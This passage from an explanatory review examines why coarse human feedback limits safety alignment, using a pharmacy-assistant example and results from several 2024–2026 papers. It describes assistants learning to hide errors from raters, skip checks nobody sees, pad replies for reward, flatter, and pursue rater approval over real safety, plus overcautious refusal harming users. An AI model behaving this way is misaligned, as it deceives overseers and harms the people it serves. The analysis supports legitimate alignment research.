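where α is larger for sentences more closely related to the question. Suppose α is 1, z has length 1, and J starts as the identity matrix, meaning nothing has been covered. The sentence adds 0.35 the first time (using natural logarithms), 0.20 the second time and 0.14 the third time. An irrelevant sentence has an α of 0 and adds nothing. The conversation's score is the sum of these gains.

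The researchers predicted that people would prefer the conversation with the higher score. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of six language models used as judges, excluding tied pairs.

| Dataset | Information gain | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (two-turn test conversations) | 84.0% | 72.3–81.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 65.8% | 60.2–66.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6% | 69.2–71.4% |

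The measure predicts preferences about as well as these judges, in less time. It took 44 to 104 seconds to score 100 pairs, while the judges took 119 to 1,173 seconds. Its lead on MT-Bench is probably only five pairs, since most of the percentages fit a set of 238 pairs. The UltraFeedback figure measures agreement with an AI judge, not with people.

He et al. say that the measure doesn't directly assess factual accuracy or safety. For example, a response could give a wrong dose that is still new and relevant to the question. On UltraFeedback, the measure agreed less with ratings of truthfulness and honesty than with ratings of helpfulness.

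The measure was proposed for evaluation and would be risky as a training reward. It counts only the information that the assistant adds, so if the pharmacy assistant asks when the child had the last dose and the parent says "two hours ago", the assistant gets no credit for the answer. Reply B, which states a dose, would probably score higher than reply A, which asks the question. The score also never falls when an assistant adds another sentence, so a model trained on it could learn to keep adding relevant facts, much as the rubric-trained models did.

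## The limits that coarse feedback places on safety alignment

If two behaviours always receive the same label, training on that label alone does not favour the safe one. Suppose the pharmacy assistant can look up a child's medication record before it replies with a dose. Raters see only the reply, which reads the same whether or not the assistant checked the record, so even careful raters can't reward the lookup.

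### Behaviours that always receive the same label

The argument has three premises:

1. The safe and unsafe behaviours receive the same label every time.
2. Labels on other behaviours don't show which of the two is better.
3. Nothing else in training favours either of them.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the argument. They model a rater who sees part of what a system did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares behaviours by their average reward under that belief. Suppose the pharmacy's rater thinks the assistant checks the record half the time. Rewards of 10 for checking and −10 for not checking average to zero, and so do rewards of −10 for checking and 10 for not checking. The rater would make the same choices under either set of rewards, however many comparisons they made, but a system trained on the second set would learn to skip the check.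 In the paper's notation, G lists the true reward of each course of action and B is a matrix of the rater's beliefs. The choices depend only on the product BG, so any change to G that B maps to zero changes no labels.

Hidden behaviour causes this problem only in some cases. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that installs software can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses them, so the rater's choices reveal only the average reward of the two cases. In another example, about how much detail to log, the choices do determine the rewards, because no assignment of rewards to individual steps could produce the only change that B does not detect.

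Developers can also make the labels differ. If a pharmacist with access to the system's logs reviewed even 1% of conversations, checked and unchecked doses would no longer always get the same label. But differing labels can favour the wrong behaviour. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden error will prefer a clean log to one that shows a failed installation, and training will then teach the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues simulated four such cases. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while a version given an exact account of what the rater could see and believed found it in three. Developers wouldn't normally have such an account.

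Labels on other behaviours help only if preferences have some structure. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that no finite number of labels is enough if there are arbitrarily large collections of reply pairs in which the preference within each pair can go either way, whatever the preferences in the rest. For a learner that has m labels and must choose among k replies, the proof uses at least 4mk² such pairs, or 16,000 for 1,000 labels and two replies. The reply the learner picks will then probably belong to a pair that the labels don't cover. Real preferences are more regular. Raters who penalise an assistant for not checking an adult's record would presumably also want it to check a child's, and a model may generalise accordingly.

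The premise that nothing else favours either behaviour is the weakest. In the usual form of RLHF, developers penalise the system for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under that penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of behaviour y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two behaviours have equal rewards, their exponential terms are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. An assistant that checked the record 80% of the time at the start would still be four times as likely to check as not to check. The labels give it no reason to prefer the safe behaviour, but its earlier training might. A small extra reward for fast replies could tip the balance the other way.

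Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how much earlier training can matter. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave. In a toy example, one spec explained a set of cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and another explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same chats expressing those preferences, and each model generalised according to the value in its own spec. The fine-tuning data were example conversations, not labels, but they were ambiguous in the same way, and the earlier documents settled the ambiguity.

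Tests of the finished system have the same weakness if the testers see only what the raters saw. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a hypothesis about a system's alignment verifiable only if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of observations. For example, a thousand good replies from the pharmacy assistant wouldn't show whether it had checked the records.

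### Labels that don't record how much better a reply is

Two improvements can also receive the same label even if one matters far more. Suppose the assistant can't tell which children have taken a second medicine, so it must either answer every parent immediately or ask every parent about this first. In nine conversations out of ten, answering immediately is better by 1 point because it saves a message. In the tenth, asking prevents an overdose. Without labelling errors, answering gets nine of the ten labels. If preventing the overdose is worth 100 points, asking is better by 91 points overall. If it is worth 5, answering is better by 4. The labels are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which policy to choose.

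Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove more generally that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always select the model the developer would most prefer. They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five raters, who reported that each one took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on preferences alone. This test favours the first model because it was trained on the kind of number it had to predict. The raters also never paid anything, so the amounts may differ from what they would actually pay.

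Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how large the resulting loss can be. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which request. The model can't distinguish between requests well enough to use the ideal strategy for each, so it has to compromise. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best achievable model on some objective by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

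Rater errors can reveal the size of a preference if they follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Zhao and colleagues show that they don't reveal it under a close variant, in which reply A wins with probability u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)), where u is a reply's value. Multiplying both values by 100 leaves that probability unchanged, so a trivial choice and a vital one can produce the same win rates.

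These are worst cases, and fairly few numerical ratings can remedy them. A number proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies is enough to keep the shortfall within a constant factor. Zhao and colleagues also think the problem has harmed reasoning training more than safety training, where RLHF has worked comparatively well. The pharmacy example suggests that the problem could still matter for safety when a rare harm has to be weighed against a frequent small convenience.

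### The lower bound in "The Alignment Bottleneck"

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) derives a minimum loss from how much information feedback can carry. Human judgement turns a person's values into feedback, and the system uses that feedback and the visible context to choose an action. The action's loss ranges from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U | The target: what the person really wants |
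| H | The rater's judgement about it |
| Y | The feedback that the rater gives |
| S | The context, such as the conversation so far |
| M | The number of possible targets, all equally likely |
| ε | The most that the right action for a target can lose |
| Δ | The least extra loss from acting on the wrong target |
| C | The most information that Y can carry about U, averaged over contexts |

C is limited by whichever stage carries less information, forming the judgement (U to H) or expressing it (H to Y). The derivation has four steps:

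1. Identifying one of M equally likely targets requires log M of information.
2. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback supplies at most C.
3. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the shortfall into a minimum probability of choosing the wrong target: 1 − (C + log 2)/log M. The log 2 term allows for uncertainty about whether the choice is right, which is at most one bit.
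4. Every wrong choice costs at least ε + Δ.

Multiplying the last two results gives

expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ)(1 − (C + log 2)/log M),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The paper uses natural logarithms, but any base works if C is in the same units. In bits, log 2 is 1.

The pharmacy example has 1,024 combinations of slots and acts, so log M is 10 bits. Suppose the right action has no loss (ε = 0) and every wrong one has the maximum loss (Δ = 1). If the feedback carries 1 bit, the floor is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. It falls to 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 at 6 bits and to zero at 9 bits.

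The lowest achievable error rate can be much higher than the floor. A two-valued label lets the system choose between at most two actions, so with 1,024 targets it will be right at most 2 times in 1,024. At 6 bits, the floor is closer to the lowest achievable rate. Feedback that revealed the whole target 60% of the time and nothing otherwise would carry 6 bits and leave an error rate of about 0.4.

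The floor also depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes are serious. Cao gives the example of ranking, where the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Two rankings of ten items may differ in only one of 45 pairs, so Δ is 1/45. With one bit of feedback, the floor is then only about 0.02, although there are over 3.6 million possible rankings.

The context can also lower the floor. The theorem assumes that the context gives no information about the target, but the parent has already supplied the child's weight band and the product's strength. That leaves 32 of the 1,024 combinations, or 5 bits of uncertainty, so the floor with one bit of feedback falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

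### Whether more labels can cross the floor

Cao concludes that adding labels can't cross the floor if the capacity and the set of targets stay fixed, because the formula doesn't contain the number of labels. This is true in the theorem's setting, where the system sees one piece of feedback for each target. The paper's analysis of larger datasets also draws a new target for every label, so it doesn't cover many labels about the same target.

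If the target stays fixed and n raters label it independently, their labels can together carry up to nC. Applying Fano's inequality to all of them gives

expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ)(1 − (nC + log 2)/log M).

The table uses the same values as before, with 1,024 targets.

| Labels about the same target | Floor if labels are perfect | Floor if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
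| 9 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 76 | 0 | 0 |

A floor of zero means only that this argument no longer rules out success. To succeed, the system would still need labels that cover different aspects of the target.

The paper's upper limit on loss, a PAC-Bayes bound, leads to the same distinction. It adds a margin to the training loss that grows with the information the system absorbs from its data and shrinks with the number of labels. If each label concerns a new target and the system absorbs one bit from each, the margin stays near 0.59 however many labels there are. But a system that has to pick one of 1,024 fixed rules needs to absorb only 10 bits in total, so its margin after 1,000 labels is about 0.07 at 95% confidence.

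Dialogue involves both fixed targets and targets that change with each conversation. The rule "Ask about other medicines before giving a dose" is fixed, and labels from thousands of conversations can help a system learn it. A user's lasting preference for short answers is also fixed, and labels can help the system learn it if it can link that user's ratings across conversations. The time of a child's last dose is a new target in each conversation, so labels on other families' conversations can't reveal it. The assistant has to ask, and the parent's answer ("about two hours ago") can carry more information than a label.

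Even with a fixed target, more labels can't recover relevant details that the raters never notice. This supports the claim that a model can't learn distinctions from labels if the raters never made them, a narrower claim than Cao's.

Cao suggests that once feedback provides no more useful information, further training fits the quirks of the feedback itself, which could help explain flattery and reward hacking. The paper reports no experiments and leaves measuring capacity to future work. In Nixon's simulations, the minimum communication rate rose roughly one for one with the gap in capacity between two agents, but those agents were small artificial ones, not human raters. Researchers could test the bound more directly by giving raters one of 1,024 secret rules and having them label replies by it. A learner's errors should fall as labels accumulate if the rule stays the same, but not if each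 label follows a new rule.

### How many bits a safe objective may need

Even a fixed target may be too complex for any practical number of labels to convey. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is so for very capable systems. Their limit on what a k-bit message can convey applies to any dataset of comparisons. In their model, a designer's true reward function, r*, scores every possible outcome. The system maximises an approximation, r̂, which the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues call both functions consequentialist because they score only the outcome, not how the system brought it about.

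The paper counts any result below a threshold, V, as catastrophic, and sets V between the average results of two kinds of robot. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective is more dangerous because it is competent enough that it might rearrange the world to achieve the wrong goal.

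The main theorem states that a system can stay above the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D/p.

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to achieve on average across environments. D measures how far the threshold is above the results of pursuing an unrelated objective:

D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)),

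where q is the average result of the best unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. Roughly, D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. That outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a list of about 1/p alternatives.

If V is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p, the probability that the easiest outcome is achievable, is one in a billion, a safe objective needs at least 4 billion bits, and therefore at least 4 billion perfect comparisons. If p is 0.5, the minimum is 8 bits. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on p and on how rare safe outcomes are.

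Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome for a coding agent as the full record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying an outcome might take terabytes, and that specifying a plan might take millions or billions of terabytes. These figures are illustrative. The terabytes probably overstate the requirement, because the theorem depends on the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to identify a safe one.

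The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one overdose is bad reveals nothing about another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Their argument seems doubtful for broad groups. Although a pharmacist can't bring about one exact conversation, they can nearly always bring about some conversation in which the child doesn't get an overdose, so p is near 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. But a very capable system might prevent overdoses by refusing medicine to everyone. The "no overdose" outcomes would then include both good and terrible ones, so they couldn't be grouped under the second theorem.

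The result also requires the designer to set the objective in advance. But developers can correct a system after they see what it does, and a system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on both. They also leave open whether the result applies to a model whose parameters are fixed after release, since such a model isn't explicitly maximising a reward.

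### What pretraining already supplies

These bounds count the information that feedback must add, but a pretrained model has already learned a great deal about what people value, including about overdoses. If it already represents 1,024 plausible sets of values, developers need only 10 bits to pick one. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* similarly suggests that, for values that are common in pretraining data, a model may only have to learn a "pointer" to something it already represents in detail.

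*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how short such a pointer can be for ordinary tasks by looking for the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance when given a pretrained model. A program might contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra parameters. Before adaptation, the three models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller model's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4.

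This is good evidence that a little information can bring out a lot of existing ability. But the researchers measured the length of the finished program, not the amount of data used to find it, so the results don't show that 4,358 binary labels would produce the same performance. High performance could also require a much longer program. SmolLM3, one of the models, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits. The study also didn't test values or safety, and a safety rule that worked 72% of the time wouldn't be good enough.

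Knowing what people value is also different from acting on it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether GPT-4's success at following instructions within moral limits should change the views of researchers who expected value alignment to be harder. If a model can judge well what is good, a developer could specify human values in a very short message telling a system to do what the model judges to be good. But the developer would still have to make the system follow that judgement when another action would earn more reward.

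Coarse labels may not be able to distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. A pretrained model can represent both "keep the child safe" and "write replies that raters consider safe". If the two goals lead to the same labels throughout training, no amount of this feedback can show which one is intended. Prior knowledge makes the intended goal easier to describe, but the labels are still the same for both goals.

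### Written specifications

Developers can describe such distinctions in words. For example, they could write in a specification, "Check the medication record even when nobody will see whether you did." Raters who see only the system's replies could not label that case. A long document can also contain thousands of times more information than a binary label.

The evidence on whether models absorb such documents is mixed. Li and colleagues report that midtraining on a Model Spec substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found little lasting benefit from a related method. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models scored about the same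 whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI. The two studies used different documents and training, so they don't directly contradict each other. A specification may have to explain why the model should behave in a certain way, and its effect has to last through later training.

Language is also a limited channel for information. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a scale from 1 to 10. Pain varies continuously, so a range of severities produces the same number. Even with unlimited data, a model that sees only the number can't recover the exact severity. The paper proves that some error always remains when a set of tasks contains more information than the language channel can carry.

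That error may be too small to matter. If severity runs from 0 to 1, the best guess from a ten-point report is typically off by about 0.03. Using a 100-point scale instead would reduce the paper's measure of loss a hundredfold. A doctor can also learn more by asking where it hurts. The result shows that written instructions can't convey everything, but the size of the remaining error is more important than the fact that some error remains.

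A more practical weakness of specifications is that their writers may not foresee every danger. Marklund and colleagues' theorem also covers rewards derived from a written constitution, because a system that maximises those rewards can exploit whatever the constitution leaves out.

### Cautious policies

A system needs less information if it can choose an action that is acceptable in many situations. When the pharmacy assistant doesn't know what a child has taken, it can ask the parent or refer them to a pharmacist without having to identify which of the 1,024 combinations applies.

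The option of making a referral lowers the floor in "The Alignment Bottleneck". Suppose a referral has a loss of 0.2 whatever the target is. Acting on the wrong target then no longer always gives a loss of 1, because a referral is wrong for almost every target and its loss is only 0.2. In the formula, ε + Δ can be at most 0.2, so with one bit of feedback the floor falls from 0.8 to at most 0.16. A system that always made a referral would have a loss of 0.2 without any feedback.

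Marklund and colleagues prove something similar for their own model. They limit the system by having it maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a harmless baseline policy),

where λ sets how hard the system pursues the reward, and the distance is a KL divergence like the penalty in RLHF. For any information budget above zero, however small, there is some proxy reward and some λ that give better results than the baseline. The proof requires that some of the harmless policies be better than others. It doesn't show how large the improvement is or how to find the right λ, and a developer who sets λ too high could still cause a catastrophe.

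Caution can itself cause harm, as when a referral at three in the morning leaves a feverish child without treatment. Mguni and colleagues describe a medical system with a rule that caps how strongly it may recommend urgent care. If a patient has a 90% chance of needing it and the cap is 60%, the system has to understate the danger even when its assessment is correct. More feedback on its replies can't correct this unless someone changes the rule.
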